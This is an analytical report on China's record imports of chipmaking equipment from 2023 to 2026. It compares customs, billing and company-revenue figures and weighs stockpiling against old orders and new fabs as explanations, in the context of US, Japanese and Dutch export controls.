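# China's surge in imports of chipmaking equipment ahead of tighter export controls, 2023 to 2026

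## The equipment, the controls and how the purchases are counted

Chipmaking equipment means the machines that turn silicon wafers into finished chips, together with their parts. China buys more of it than any other country, and the most capable machines come from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. From mid-2023, Chinese firms bought foreign equipment at record rates while those three governments tightened their export controls. *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (David and Stewart, 2024) counted $42.5 billion of imports in 2023. A 2025 report of the same title from their think tank, Silverado Policy Accelerator, put the 2024 total at $49.2 billion. The widely quoted figure of "almost $40 billion" comes from Bloomberg's *China Buys Near-Record $40 Billion of Chip Gear to Beat US Curbs* (2024) and covers only 2023.

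Observers disagree about why the purchases rose. Chinese chipmakers may have been hoarding tools before they lost access to them, taking delivery of orders placed years earlier, or fitting out new factories. Most of the evidence is trade and sales statistics, and the published totals for 2024 alone differ by more than $18 billion.

### The machines and their makers

A fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, builds each chip in layers. A deposition tool lays a thin film on the wafer, and a coating machine spreads a light-sensitive chemical over the film. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. Another machine develops the exposed pattern, and an etching tool removes the film wherever the chemical no longer protects it. Inspection tools check for defects and measure the result, and the cycle starts again for the next layer. Each chip passes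 through more than a hundred different pieces of equipment, so having too few etchers can limit a fab's output even if it has plenty of lithography machines.

Lithography limits how small the circuits can be. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines make most of the world's chips. The most capable kind, immersion DUV, projects light through a layer of water and can make chips of the 7-nanometre generation. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines make the finest patterns, and China has never been able to buy one. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and holds about 83 per cent of the lithography market. Its Japanese competitors, Canon and Nikon, sell mainly older types. ASML's machines sold for an average of about $42 million each in 2024, so a hundred of them can equal a month of China's equipment imports in value.

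Four other companies dominate the remaining steps: Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA of the United States, and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Lam Research makes tools for etching, deposition and cleaning. Tokyo Electron competes with it in all three and also makes coating and developing machines. Applied Materials sells in most segments except lithography and coating, and KLA specialises in inspection and measurement. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party obtained sales data from these four and ASML, and estimates that the five account for 80 to 85 per cent of the world market. That share is a little rough because the committee divided the companies' total revenue, including servicing, by an industry total for equipment alone.

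Chinese toolmakers supplied 14 per cent of their home market in 2023, up from 6 per cent in 2020, with most of the gains outside lithography. A 2015 Chinese government roadmap set targets of 2025 for a domestic immersion DUV machine and 2030 for an EUV machine. In April 2026 ASML, Canon and Nikon were still the only companies able to make commercially viable lithography machines, according to Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. Lack of money does not explain the delay, since CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that Naura, one of the largest Chinese toolmakers, received $1.3 billion of state support in 2021, before the main American controls existed.

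Fabs also depend on the original makers for maintenance and spare parts after the sale, so a Chinese chipmaker that fears new controls has reason to buy parts early as well as whole machines.

### The October 2022 rules and the two kinds of control

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department issued rules on supercomputers, advanced computing chips, the production of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The equipment controls distinguish advanced chips from mature ones. Logic chips, which carry out computations, count as advanced at 16/14 nanometres and below. The department chose that generation partly because it introduced a new, three-dimensional transistor and partly because China had little capacity to make such chips. Flash memory counts as advanced at 128 layers or more, and working memory (DRAM) at roughly 18 nanometres and below. Americans also need a licence to support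 Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, even to service machines already installed.

Some controls apply to a type of tool and cover every buyer in China. By 2025 the American list held more than three dozen types, all needed only for advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands introduced similar lists in 2023 for their own companies, which the US rules mostly do not reach. Other controls apply to particular buyers. Exports to organisations on the US Commerce Department's Entity List need a licence, and the list has included SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, since December 2020.

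Most etching, deposition and cleaning machines can make both mature and advanced chips, so a country-wide ban on them would also stop production of mature chips. The United States has restricted them only for particular buyers. It treated ASML's NXT:1980i, an older immersion DUV machine, in the same way. From late 2023, American rules required a licence to export it to a few advanced fabs, among them SMIC's 7-nanometre lines, but not to other Chinese fabs. This control depends on the machine staying where the seller delivered it.

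Companies on the Entity List can still buy American tools if the Commerce Department licenses the sale. From January 2021, two of the five toolmakers filed 262 licence applications for exports to SMIC and its affiliates. By late 2024 the department had approved 149 and denied 27, with the rest pending or returned without a decision. The approved tools were probably for mature chips. Dutch and Japanese companies rarely needed an American licence, so a listing that restricted Lam Research's sales to a customer could leave Tokyo Electron free to supply it.

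Most of the trade described here was therefore legal. The committee favours much broader countrywide bans and uses strong language about the sales, but it does not allege that any toolmaker broke the law.

### Three ways of counting

Chinese customs officers record equipment as it enters the country. The State Council of China's *中华人民共和国海关统计条例* (2005), the regulation on customs statistics, requires them to value each import at its price plus freight and insurance to the Chinese border, and to date it by the day customs releases it. The figures include second-hand machines but not maintenance and repair, which official statistics treat as trade in services.

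Analysts then decide which product codes to add up. They usually start with HS 8486, the customs heading for chipmaking machines, which also covers parts for those machines and equipment for making flat displays. David and Stewart leave out the display equipment and add two codes for instruments that test and inspect wafers and chips. Their total still includes some machinery for making solar panels, because it shares codes with chip tools. Such choices can change how years rank. 2023 was a record year by David and Stewart's count but second to 2021 by Bloomberg's. Quartz reported that imports passed $41 billion in 2021.

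Customs records list both the country where goods originated and the country that shipped them, and each supplying country's share depends heavily on which one an analyst uses. Nikkei Asia uses the shipping country and finds only about $2 billion of direct imports from the United States in 2025, although the three American toolmakers, which ship many tools from Southeast Asia, earned nearly $19 billion in China in that fiscal year. Silverado Policy Accelerator's *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026) uses the same official records and attributes $4.6 billion to the United States, or 9 per cent of $51.1 billion.

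The industry association SEMI adds up billings, the value of equipment that suppliers invoice in a period, as reported by its members and those of SEAJ, the Japanese equipment association. It assigns billings to regions by place of delivery. SEAJ's *2024年の世界半導体製造装置販売額は前年比10％増の1,171億ドル* (2025) attributes Taiwan's 16 per cent fall in 2024 partly to Taiwanese companies investing abroad, which would not lower Taiwan's figure if the buyer's nationality decided the region. Billings include machines for packaging and testing finished chips. They can also include a Chinese toolmaker's sale to a Chinese fab, if the toolmaker reports to SEMI, even though the machine never crosses a border.

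Company revenue, the remaining measure, is counted by the customer's location and includes servicing. Companies report it by fiscal year, and fiscal 2024 ended before December 2024 for four of the five toolmakers. The House committee also converted ASML's euros and Tokyo Electron's yen to dollars at one fixed rate per currency for all years, so its dollar totals depend on the rates it chose.

These differences affect the totals for 2024. The lowest comes from Nikkei, which counted only the major supplying countries. The Chinese trade publication ijiwei used the full customs figures, as reported in TrendForce's *China’s 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025). The highest is from SEMI (2025), rounded to $49.6 billion; it is $49.55 billion in SEAJ's table.

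| Total for 2024 | Compiler | Measure | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30.9 billion | Nikkei | Chinese customs data | Major supplying countries only |
| $38 billion | House Select Committee on the CCP | Company revenue, fiscal 2024 | Five toolmakers, with servicing |
| $47.1 billion | ijiwei, via TrendForce | Chinese customs data | All supplying countries |
| $49.2 billion | Silverado Policy Accelerator | Chinese customs data | Adds test and inspection instruments, omits display machines |
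| About $49.5 billion | SEMI | Billings | Equipment delivered in China, with packaging and test machines |

Nikkei's figure probably covers fewer products as well as fewer countries. Nikkei Asia puts imports from Japan at a little over $42 billion for the six years from 2020 to 2025. But David and Stewart's figure for 2023 and ijiwei's for 2024 and the first half of 2025 add up to almost $32 billion, which would leave an implausibly low $10 billion or so for the other three and a half years.

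The missing suppliers account for most of the gap between $38 billion and the higher totals. If the five toolmakers had the same share of the market in China as they do worldwide, about 83 per cent, their $38 billion would imply total sales in China of about $46 billion. Differences in fiscal years, exchange rates and the treatment of servicing could easily explain the rest. The $2.1 billion difference between the ijiwei and Silverado figures is harder to explain because TrendForce does not give ijiwei's product codes, but the most likely cause is the extra instruments that Silverado includes.

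Silverado and SEMI agree to within 1 per cent for 2024. That looks like confirmation until one compares the growth rates.

### Why growth in 2024 was 17, 21 or 35 per cent

Silverado reports 17 per cent growth in 2024. A Chinese customs official gave 21 per cent, according to Xinhua's *China's foreign trade hits new high in 2024* (2025), and SEMI gives 35 per cent.

Currency explains a small part of the difference between the two customs figures, because Silverado counts in dollars while the Chinese announcement gave its totals and growth rates in yuan. The yuan's average value fell by only about 1 per cent against the dollar between 2023 and 2024, which leaves roughly three percentage points of the difference to explain. Differences in product coverage can account for most of that. Comparing ijiwei's $47.1 billion with Bloomberg's "almost $40 billion" for 2023 gives growth of at least 18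 per cent in dollars, and a point more in yuan.

SEMI's total for 2024 nearly matches Silverado's, so its growth figure of 35 per cent must differ because of the 2023 base. SEMI (2024) put China's billings for 2023 at $36.6 billion, almost $6 billion below David and Stewart's import figure. The most likely explanation is timing. Imports rose steeply towards the end of 2023, reaching $4.3 billion in October, up from $2.4 billion a year earlier, according to Cao's *China sees surge in value of semiconductor-manufacturing equipment orders*. If suppliers invoiced their machines about three months after customs released them, much of that late rise would appear in the billings for 2024, and the two sets of figures would nearly agree.

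SEMI's growth rate for 2023 implies billings of about $28 billion in 2022, whereas Bloomberg's implies imports of about $35 billion. A delay in invoicing probably doesn't explain this gap, because imports in October 2022 were below that year's monthly average, so a delay should, if anything, have pushed billings above imports. It seems more likely that the customs totals for 2022 and 2023 included several billion dollars of goods that SEMI's members did not bill as new chip equipment, and that by 2024 these had shrunk or something else had offset them. Solar machinery and second-hand tools may account for the difference, but neither total shows them separately.

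The five toolmakers' reported revenue from China rose by 66 per cent between 2022 and 2024, which is closer to the rise of about 75 per cent in SEMI's billings than to the rise of about a third in customs totals. The two steeper figures are probably more accurate for sales by the large foreign toolmakers, but the customs data remain the direct measure of the value of everything that crossed the border.

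### Three explanations and what each predicts

Stockpiling means buying tools or parts earlier, or in larger numbers, than current production plans need, for fear of losing access. Cao interpreted the import figures as stockpiling in a late 2023 report, as did the leaders of the House committee in their letters to the toolmakers. If they were right, purchases should rise before each new rule, especially for the types of tool it will cover, and then drop while chipmakers use what they have stored. Machines should sit in crates or unused in fabs, and chip output should grow much more slowly than spending on equipment. Purchases may not drop even if chipmakers are stockpiling, though, because when governments tighten their rules every year, fear of the next round can keep purchases high for a long time.

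Some of the toolmakers gave the committee another explanation. They said customers outside China cut their spending in 2023, which freed capacity to ship a backlog of Chinese orders from 2021 and 2022. This is consistent with SEMI's figures, which show that billings in 2023 fell by 27 per cent in Taiwan and 7 per cent in South Korea but rose by 29 per cent in China. Chinese buyers were also waiting for equipment. SMIC said in February 2023 that it was delaying a new factory because equipment was hard to get (Fortune, 2023). If the toolmakers' explanation is right, Chinese purchases should fall once the old orders have shipped, and China's share of sales should fall as other customers return. Few tools should lie idle, because the fabs had been waiting for them, and chip output should pick up within a few quarters. The toolmakers had an interest in presenting the sales as old commitments,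 but the claim can be checked against their order books.

If Chinese firms bought the tools mainly to equip new fabs, imports should follow the pace of construction and stay high for as long as it continues, regardless of when export controls take effect. SEMI expected 42 fabs to start up worldwide in 2024, 18 of them in China, according to TrendForce. The purchases should be whole sets of tools, sent to the places where fabs are being built. Chip output should also rise, but later, because engineers need time to install and tune a production line. Any idle tools would be a sign of weak demand for chips, though this is hard to tell from stockpiling from outside the factory.

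A single purchase can also have more than one explanation. A chipmaker that builds a new fab two years early because it expects a ban is equipping a real factory, but it is buying the equipment sooner because of the controls. The House committee describes Chinese firms' bulk purchases of immersion DUV machines, "purportedly for legacy fabs", as stockpiling. The stricter definition used here counts those purchases as stockpiling only if the firms buy more machines than the fabs' production plans require.

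## 2023: buying before the Japanese and Dutch rules took effect

Chinese buyers knew of most of the 2023 deadlines months ahead. Japan and the Netherlands both announced their plans in March. Japan's rules took effect on 23 July and the Dutch ones on 1 September, although ASML could keep delivering its restricted machines until the end of the year. The United States gave much less notice. It released updated rules on 17 October, and most of the changes took effect on 17 November.

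### What the new rules covered

Japan's trade ministry issued its regulations on 23 May, according to CSIS's translation of the documents, *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). They required exporters to get a licence for 23 types of tool. The IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* lists eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The rules apply to every destination, but the law firm Hogan Lovells notes that exporters can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, which include the United States, South Korea and Taiwan but not China.

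The Dutch list is shorter. *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), the order printed in the government gazette Staatscourant, covers three kinds of deposition tool, protective films for EUV masks and the more capable DUV lithography machines. A DUV machine is covered if it meets two conditions. It must be able to resolve features of 45 nanometres or smaller, calculated as the wavelength of the light times 0.25, divided by the aperture of the lens. It must also line up a new pattern with the one already on the wafer to within 1.5 nanometres. An immersion machine with 193-nanometre light and an aperture of 1.35 can resolve about 36 nanometres by this formula, while machines that project the same light through air stay above 50. ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion models meet both conditions. The older NXT:1980i aligns patterns slightly less precisely and falls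 outside the order.

Dutch officials expected only 24 licence applications at first and about 20 a year after that. The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said in the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) that publishing the order two months early would give companies time to adapt. Early publication also gave their customers time to take delivery. On 1 September ASML announced that it had the licences it needed to ship the NXT:2000i and its successors to China for the rest of 2023, according to TiPost's *ASML* (2023), so the effective deadline for these machines was the end of December.

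The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) amended the American rules of October 2022. It replaced one category of controlled equipment with a longer list, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* (2023). Applied Materials' chief executive, Gary Dickerson, told investors that the changes mainly aligned American rules with those of other countries, and the company expected no further material effect on its business. ASML expected to lose immersion lithography sales at "a handful" of Chinese fabs.

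### What Chinese customs recorded

David and Stewart found that China imported less chipmaking equipment in the first half of 2023 than in the first half of 2022, but that imports then rose sharply. China imported about $5 billion of equipment in June and July combined, up 70 per cent from $2.9 billion a year earlier, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *China Imports $5 Billion Worth of Chipmaking Tools* (2023). The buyers included SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and new fabs backed by local governments.

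Cao's October figure of $4.3 billion, up nearly 80 per cent on a year earlier, is not comparable with the Financial Times figure for June and July. Cao's figure includes machines for making blank wafers and flat displays. The Financial Times probably counted only machines that make integrated circuits, because its figure of $2.9 billion for the same two months of 2022 is less than half of what Bloomberg's annual total would imply. China imported about $1.6 billion of integrated-circuit machines a month in 2022.

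The new American rule is unlikely to have caused the October rise, although Cao connected the two. The rule came out on 17 October, and most machines that customs released that month must have left their makers before then. But buyers may have expected a tightening, since the previous year's rules had also come in October.

Imports of lithography machines from the Netherlands rose by the largest percentages. DIGITIMES (2023), citing the South China Morning Post, gives year-on-year increases of 1,677 per cent in July, 343 per cent in August and 1,850 per cent in September, when imports reached $1.3 billion. In December they rose by almost 1,000 per cent to $1.1 billion, according to Bloomberg's report in the Taipei Times. These percentages are high in large part because the 2022 months were weak. They imply imports of less than $70 million in September 2022 and about $100 million that December,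 or five to seven machines at the year's average price. The 2022 average for Dutch equipment, about $214 million a month, is a fairer baseline. Imports were six times that average in September 2023 and five times in December.

China imported 176 Dutch lithography machines in 2023, up from 78 in 2022 and 93 in 2021, according to *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands* (Hsiao, 2024). The average price of Dutch equipment roughly doubled, from about $14 million to almost $30 million, which Hsiao attributes to purchases of more capable DUV machines. Hsiao's customs figures cover only equipment for making integrated circuits, and they show that growth was uneven across production steps.

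| Imports of equipment for making integrated circuits | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | $4.0 billion | $8.8 billion | +121% |
| Deposition | $5.1 billion | $6.8 billion | +34% |
| Etching and stripping | $4.6 billion | $5.2 billion | +12% |
| Heat treatment, ion implantation and other | $5.0 billion | $6.7 billion | +32% |
| Total | $18.7 billion | $27.4 billion | +46% |

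Lithography accounted for 55 per cent of the increase. Imports of everything else grew by 26 per cent, which fits David and Stewart's emphasis on new fabs for mature chips. But new fabs need whole sets of tools, so they alone don't easily explain why lithography imports grew more than four times as fast. Part of the gap probably reflects Chinese toolmakers' gains outside lithography. The other likely causes are ASML's backlog of orders from 2022 and its customers' rush to beat the Dutch deadline.

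China imported almost $40 billion of chipmaking equipment of all kinds in 2023, up 14 per cent on the year before, according to Bloomberg. People often misdate this figure to 2024, probably because Bloomberg published it on 22 January of that year. By contrast, China's total imports of goods fell by 5.5 per cent in 2023, and its imports of finished chips fell by 15.4 per cent, to $349.4 billion.

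Imports of equipment for making integrated circuits grew about three times as fast as Bloomberg's total. If that total covers the whole customs heading, imports of everything else under it, mostly parts and machines for making wafers and displays, must have fallen from about $16 billion to about $12 billion. The 14 per cent figure would then considerably understate how much more Chinese chipmakers spent on foreign machines for their production lines.

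David and Stewart's total of $42.5 billion was almost $4 billion above the previous high in their series. The exporting countries' own records add up to $42.3 billion, close to the total from Chinese customs records. China recorded imports of $11.1 billion from Japan, $7.5 billion from the Netherlands, $6.9 billion from Singapore and $5.9 billion from the United States. Singapore recorded $9 billion in exports to China, about $2 billion more than China did, so some of the equipment passing through Singapore probably came from elsewhere.

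### China's share of the toolmakers' revenue

In the toolmakers' accounts, the jump came in the third quarter of 2023. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter to 24 per cent in the second and 46 per cent in the third, TrendForce reported. At Applied Materials, China's share of revenue was about 19 per cent from November 2022 to April 2023, 27 per cent from May to July (Applied Materials, 2023) and 44 per cent from August to October (Applied Materials, 2023). Lam Research's *Form 8-K* (2023) gives 48 per cent for July to September. For Japanese toolmakers, Hsiao gives only a range of 30 to 50 per cent over the year.

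China's share of a company's sales can also rise because other customers are buying less. Lam's total revenue was 31 per cent lower than a year earlier, so China's 48 per cent share partly reflects weak sales elsewhere. Applied's total revenue for August to October was flat. Its sales to China rose by $1.6 billion from the same months of 2022, while sales to Taiwan fell by $1.1 billion and sales to South Korea by $0.3 billion. Over the full financial year Applied earned $7.25 billion in China, the same as the year before, because its 2023 surge was a single very strong quarter after a poor winter and spring.

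Applied Materials' chief financial officer, Brice Hill, said in the company's *Q4 Fiscal 2023 Earnings Call* (2023) that the growth came largely from tools for older kinds of DRAM, which contributed close to $500 million. But revenue from China rose by more than $1.2 billion in that quarter alone, so these tools explain less than half of the increase.

The Japanese and Dutch rules didn't cover most of Applied's and Lam's exports, yet the two companies' sales to China jumped at about the same time as ASML's. Their Chinese customers can't have been rushing to beat the Dutch deadline. They may have feared that American restrictions would come next, or needed etching and deposition tools to use with the new lithography machines.

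### Old orders and early deliveries

In October 2023, ASML told investors that delays by other customers had freed machines for old Chinese orders. In Insider Monkey's *ASML Holding N.V. (NASDAQ:ASML) Q3 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), chief executive Peter Wennink said that most of the Chinese orders shipped in 2023 had been placed in 2022. Over the previous two years, ASML had filled "significantly less than 50%" of Chinese demand because worldwide orders exceeded what it could build. Wennink also said that the Chinese orders were prepaid and that he did not expect ASML to deliver as much from its backlog in 2024. In an interview transcribed in Alpha Spread's *ASML Holding NV*, chief financial officer Roger Dassen said that some of the third-quarter orders dated from 2021.

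Bloomberg, in a report carried by the South China Morning Post, instead said that Chinese chipmakers had "boosted orders ahead of looming export controls". ASML's account of when the orders were placed is more convincing, because the company knows its own order book. The falls in Applied's sales to Taiwan and South Korea also support the claim that other customers were holding back.

However, Chinese chipmakers could have placed even the older orders because they feared losing access to equipment after the American restrictions of 2020 and October 2022. Customers who expect to receive less than half of what they order also have a reason to order more than they need, although having to pay in advance makes that expensive.

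Chinese customers also appear to have kept ordering in 2023. Wennink put China's share of ASML's backlog at about 20 per cent, unchanged from earlier in the year, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). With a backlog of just over €35 billion, that is about €7 billion of Chinese orders. ASML delivered roughly €2.4 billion of machines to China in the third quarter, so keeping the share at 20 per cent would have required almost €2 billion of new Chinese orders that quarter, close to the €2.1 billion ASML booked for everything except EUV machines. The 20 per cent was a rough figure, so new orders could have been much lower, but a steady share is hard to reconcile with a backlog that was only running down.

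Wennink also estimated that the coming restrictions would cover only 10 to 15 per cent of the machines shipped to China that year. ASML could still sell the other models there in 2024. If buyers had mainly been trying to beat the Dutch deadline, the restricted models would probably have made up much more of the total.

The monthly figures nevertheless suggest that the deadlines affected when machines arrived. Hsiao reports that imports of Japanese equipment grew fastest in July, the month Japan's rules took effect, and in December. The value of all imported equipment for integrated circuits nearly tripled in December from a year earlier, while the number of machines rose by only 29 per cent. Buyers were therefore taking much more expensive tools just before the Dutch licences ran out. The December total would have been higher if ASML had not cancelled some deliveries of its best DUV machines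 at the US government's request, weeks before the ban. The deadlines don't fully explain December's growth, since no Japanese rule took effect that month and imports in December 2022 were weak.

The clearest evidence of early buying comes from SMIC. In November 2023 it raised its planned capital spending for the year to $7.5 billion, 18 per cent more than in 2022, having previously expected no increase. Pan (2023) reports in *Tech war* that co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said SMIC would let suppliers deliver earlier because geopolitics was complicating shipment times, and that deliveries by the end of the year would "increase substantially" over the original forecast. According to DIGITIMES, SMIC had also applied early for the foreign government approvals that many tools required, and took advantage of the weak world market to ask suppliers for early delivery.

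SMIC had no immediate need for more capacity. It was using only 77.1 per cent of what it had (SMIC, 2023), and Zhao saw little sign of strong growth in 2024. He said the tools were for fabs that SMIC had already started to build, and that short-term demand did not affect its long-term plans. Buying them early because of geopolitics is still stockpiling, even if SMIC installed every machine immediately. About three quarters of SMIC's capital spending goes on equipment, so the increase over its earlier plan comes to roughly $0.9 billion of tools. That equals only about a tenth of the year's growth in imports of equipment for integrated circuits, or less if SMIC bought some of the tools from Chinese suppliers.

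## 2024: the record year

China's imports of chipmaking equipment stayed high after ASML's licences for its best immersion machines expired at the end of 2023. In January and February 2024 China imported 32 Dutch lithography machines, 256 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chipmaking tool purchases skyrocket*. Some of them may have left the Netherlands before the deadline, but 16 machines a month was close to the 2023 average. Imports for the whole year came to between $47 billion and $49 billion, a record until 2025, when they were slightly higher.

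### Imports by month and by source

Chinese firms imported almost $26 billion of chipmaking equipment from January to July 2024, a record for those months, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Imports of Chip Gear Hit Record $26 Billion This Year* (2024). They imported about $18 billion in the same months of 2023.

After July, imports stopped growing year on year. Subtracting the seven-month figures from the annual totals leaves about $21 billion for August to December 2024, compared with nearly $22 billion for the same months of 2023. The small fall may not be real, because the 2024 total comes from ijiwei and the 2023 total from Bloomberg. But a large rush before the new rules of September and December would still be visible in these figures, and there is none. Buyers kept importing at about the already very high pace of late 2023. The monthly average rose from $3.7 billion before August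 to $4.2 billion afterwards, but TrendForce reports that ijiwei found the fourth quarter usually has a large share of the year's imports.

Japan supplied $14.3 billion of the 2024 total, or 30 per cent. That is about $3 billion more than David and Stewart counted for 2023, so Japanese equipment probably accounted for close to half of the year's growth. ijiwei's growth rates for 2025 imply imports from Japan of $6.6 billion in the first half of 2024 and $7.7 billion in the second. In Japan's own trade figures, exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 61.6 per cent year on year in August, to $1.29 billion, according to TechNode's *Japan's chip-making equipment exports to China surge by 61.6% y-o-y in August* (2024).

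The next largest sources were the Netherlands, Singapore and the United States, in that order, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator. The Taipei Times reported that equipment sales helped push Dutch exports to China above $2 billion in July, for only the second time on record.

### The Dutch and American rules

On 6 September, the Dutch government announced that companies would need a licence from the next day to export more types of DUV lithography machine outside the European Union. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) stressed that officials would judge each application separately and that the measure was not a ban.

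The rule covered two older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, and partly settled a dispute over who should license them. The United States had restricted their sale to some Chinese fabs since October 2023, citing their American parts. Dutch members of parliament asked how this affected Dutch sovereignty, and ASML struggled to comply with two licensing systems, according to a Reuters report in XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. From September, ASML applied to the Dutch government for licenses instead, according to its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). The Dutch requirement applied to every Chinese buyer, unlike the American one, so makers of mature chips could still buy the machines, but only with Dutch approval.

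The American rules of 2 December were much broader. They covered 24 types of equipment, including tools for etching, deposition, lithography and inspection, and added 140 names to the Entity List, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). The new names included fabs, Chinese toolmakers and investment companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2024) describes the equipment controls as a mix of additions and revisions, so not all 24 types were newly restricted.

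The United States also claimed authority over some equipment made abroad if it contained any American-made chip. It exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, but not Malaysia, South Korea or Israel, where the large toolmakers also have factories. The rules took effect immediately, although companies had until 31 December to comply with some of them. They came too late to reduce 2024 imports much. Chinese buyers had known since at least August that American, Japanese and Dutch officials were working on further restrictions, so any early buying would have begun well before December.

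### ASML and "half of sales"

China accounted for about half of ASML's system sales, the revenue from machines alone, in the first three quarters of 2024. News reports that year often called these simply ASML's sales. China's share in the second quarter was 49 per cent, according to Techzine's *ASML sells huge amount of chip machines to China while it still*, and ASML (2025) gives the shares for the rest of the year.

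| 2024 | ASML's system sales | China's share | Approximate sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | €4.0 billion | 49% | €1.9 billion |
| Second quarter | €4.8 billion | 49% | €2.3 billion |
| Third quarter | €5.9 billion | 47% | €2.8 billion |
| Fourth quarter | €7.1 billion | 27% | €1.9 billion |
| Full year | €21.8 billion | 41% | €8.9 billion |

China's share of ASML's sales fell by 20 percentage points in the fourth quarter, but sales to China fell only to about their first-quarter level. The share fell mostly because sales to other customers rose by about 65 per cent, especially in South Korea and the United States. China's share had been so high in the first quarter partly because other customers were buying little.

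ASML's sales to China in the second quarter of 2024 were more than 70 per cent higher than a year earlier. The table shows that they rose by roughly 21 per cent from the first quarter, but the Taipei Times reported 21 per cent as the year-on-year increase. Sales to China were €2.3 billion, or 37 per cent of total revenue, which includes servicing. The newspaper put the share at almost half.

In 2024 as a whole, China accounted for 41 per cent of ASML's system sales, 36 per cent of its total revenue and 59 per cent of the lithography machines it sold. The share of total revenue is lower than the share of system sales because total revenue includes the €6.5 billion that ASML's *Financial statements US GAAP Q4 2024* records for servicing and upgrades, only about a fifth of which came from China. The share of machines is higher because Chinese firms can't buy EUV machines, which sold for an average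 of almost €190 million, compared with about €34 million for DUV machines. ASML sold 44 EUV machines and 374 DUV machines, and Chinese customers bought roughly 247, or two thirds of the DUV machines.

ASML's system sales to China rose by about 40 per cent between 2023 and 2024, while its sales to Taiwan fell from €6.6 billion to €2.4 billion. The company's total system sales hardly changed. Weak demand elsewhere therefore left ASML with capacity for Chinese orders, as it had in 2023.

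### The other toolmakers

China accounted for 39 per cent of the five large toolmakers' combined revenue in fiscal 2024, up from about 25 per cent in fiscal 2022. These figures come from an eleven-month inquiry by the House Select Committee on the CCP, which published its results in October 2025.

The committee's figures on restricted customers also allow estimates of total sales to China for some of the companies. Lam's sales there were about $4.4 billion in fiscal 2023, or 26 per cent of its revenue, and about $6.3 billion in fiscal 2024, or 42 per cent. Its sales to the rest of the world fell by roughly $4 billion between those years, so more than half of the rise in China's share came from weaker sales elsewhere. In fiscal 2024, Tokyo Electron's sales to China were about $5.8 billion and ASML's were about $11.6 billion, including servicing. That leaves around $14 billion for Applied Materials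 and KLA together.

### Immersion lithography

Chinese customers bought 26 per cent of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2022, 45 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024, according to the House Select Committee. ASML sold 125 of these machines worldwide in 2023 and 129 in 2024, so Chinese customers' purchases rose from about 56 to about 90, while other customers' fell from about 69 to about 39. China's share rose partly because other customers bought less. If they had bought as many machines as in 2023, China's share in 2024 would have been 57 per cent.

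Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, but some of the new orders replaced orders for the newer NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which fell to zero because of the Dutch restrictions. If the committee's order figures match deliveries, and nearly all of the 90 machines in 2024 were NXT:1980is, then China bought about 30 of that model in 2023 and about 26 newer ones. The figure for newer machines fits an estimate by ASML's chief executive that the coming restrictions would cover 10 to 15 per cent of the machines shipped to China in 2023, or 20 to 30 machines. About 26 of the 60 additional NXT:1980is in 2024 would then have replaced models that Chinese firms could no longer buy, and the other 34 or so would have increased the total.

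The committee calls these purchases stockpiling and suspects that some of the machines went to advanced fabs. That is possible, since the NXT:1980i suits both 28-nanometre and 7-nanometre production. But the committee does not document a case or give a count of unused machines.

### Sales to restricted companies

The committee calls a company "restricted" if it or a parent appears on the Entity List, on a Treasury list that bars Americans from some investments, or on a Defense Department list of companies with military links. The last two lists do not limit equipment exports, so a sale to a restricted company did not always need a licence.

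In fiscal 2024, the five toolmakers sold about $5 billion of equipment and services to companies that were restricted at the time, which made up 13 per cent of their revenue from China. ASML accounted for $2.98 billion, Tokyo Electron for $1.23 billion and the three American companies together for $786 million. The American companies' sales to these customers had fallen by 56 per cent since 2022, while those of ASML and Tokyo Electron had more than tripled.

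Many other buyers were restricted soon afterwards. Between 2022 and 2024, the four toolmakers other than Applied Materials earned 45 per cent of their China revenue from companies that were on one of the lists by February 2025. Three of these companies, SwaySure, Pengxinxu (PST) and SiEn, were among every toolmaker's top 30 Chinese customers. The United States added them to the Entity List only in December 2024. The committee links all three to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip design company.

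Lam's sales changed the most. Its revenue from companies already restricted fell from about $1.3 billion in fiscal 2023 to $0.4 billion in fiscal 2024. Over the same period, its revenue from companies that the United States restricted later rose from about $0.4 billion to $3.3 billion, more than half of its China revenue. The committee suggests that Lam may have redirected sales to companies taking the place of its restricted customers.

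Stockpiling could produce the same pattern, because a company that expects to be added to the Entity List has good reason to buy American tools first, and these companies' links to Huawei gave them grounds to expect it. But the committee also found that they were buying large amounts of equipment for every stage of production, as a company would when fitting out a new fab. They were most likely equipping real factories and hurrying to do so before they lost access to American tools. Sales data cannot show whether they bought more than the factories needed.

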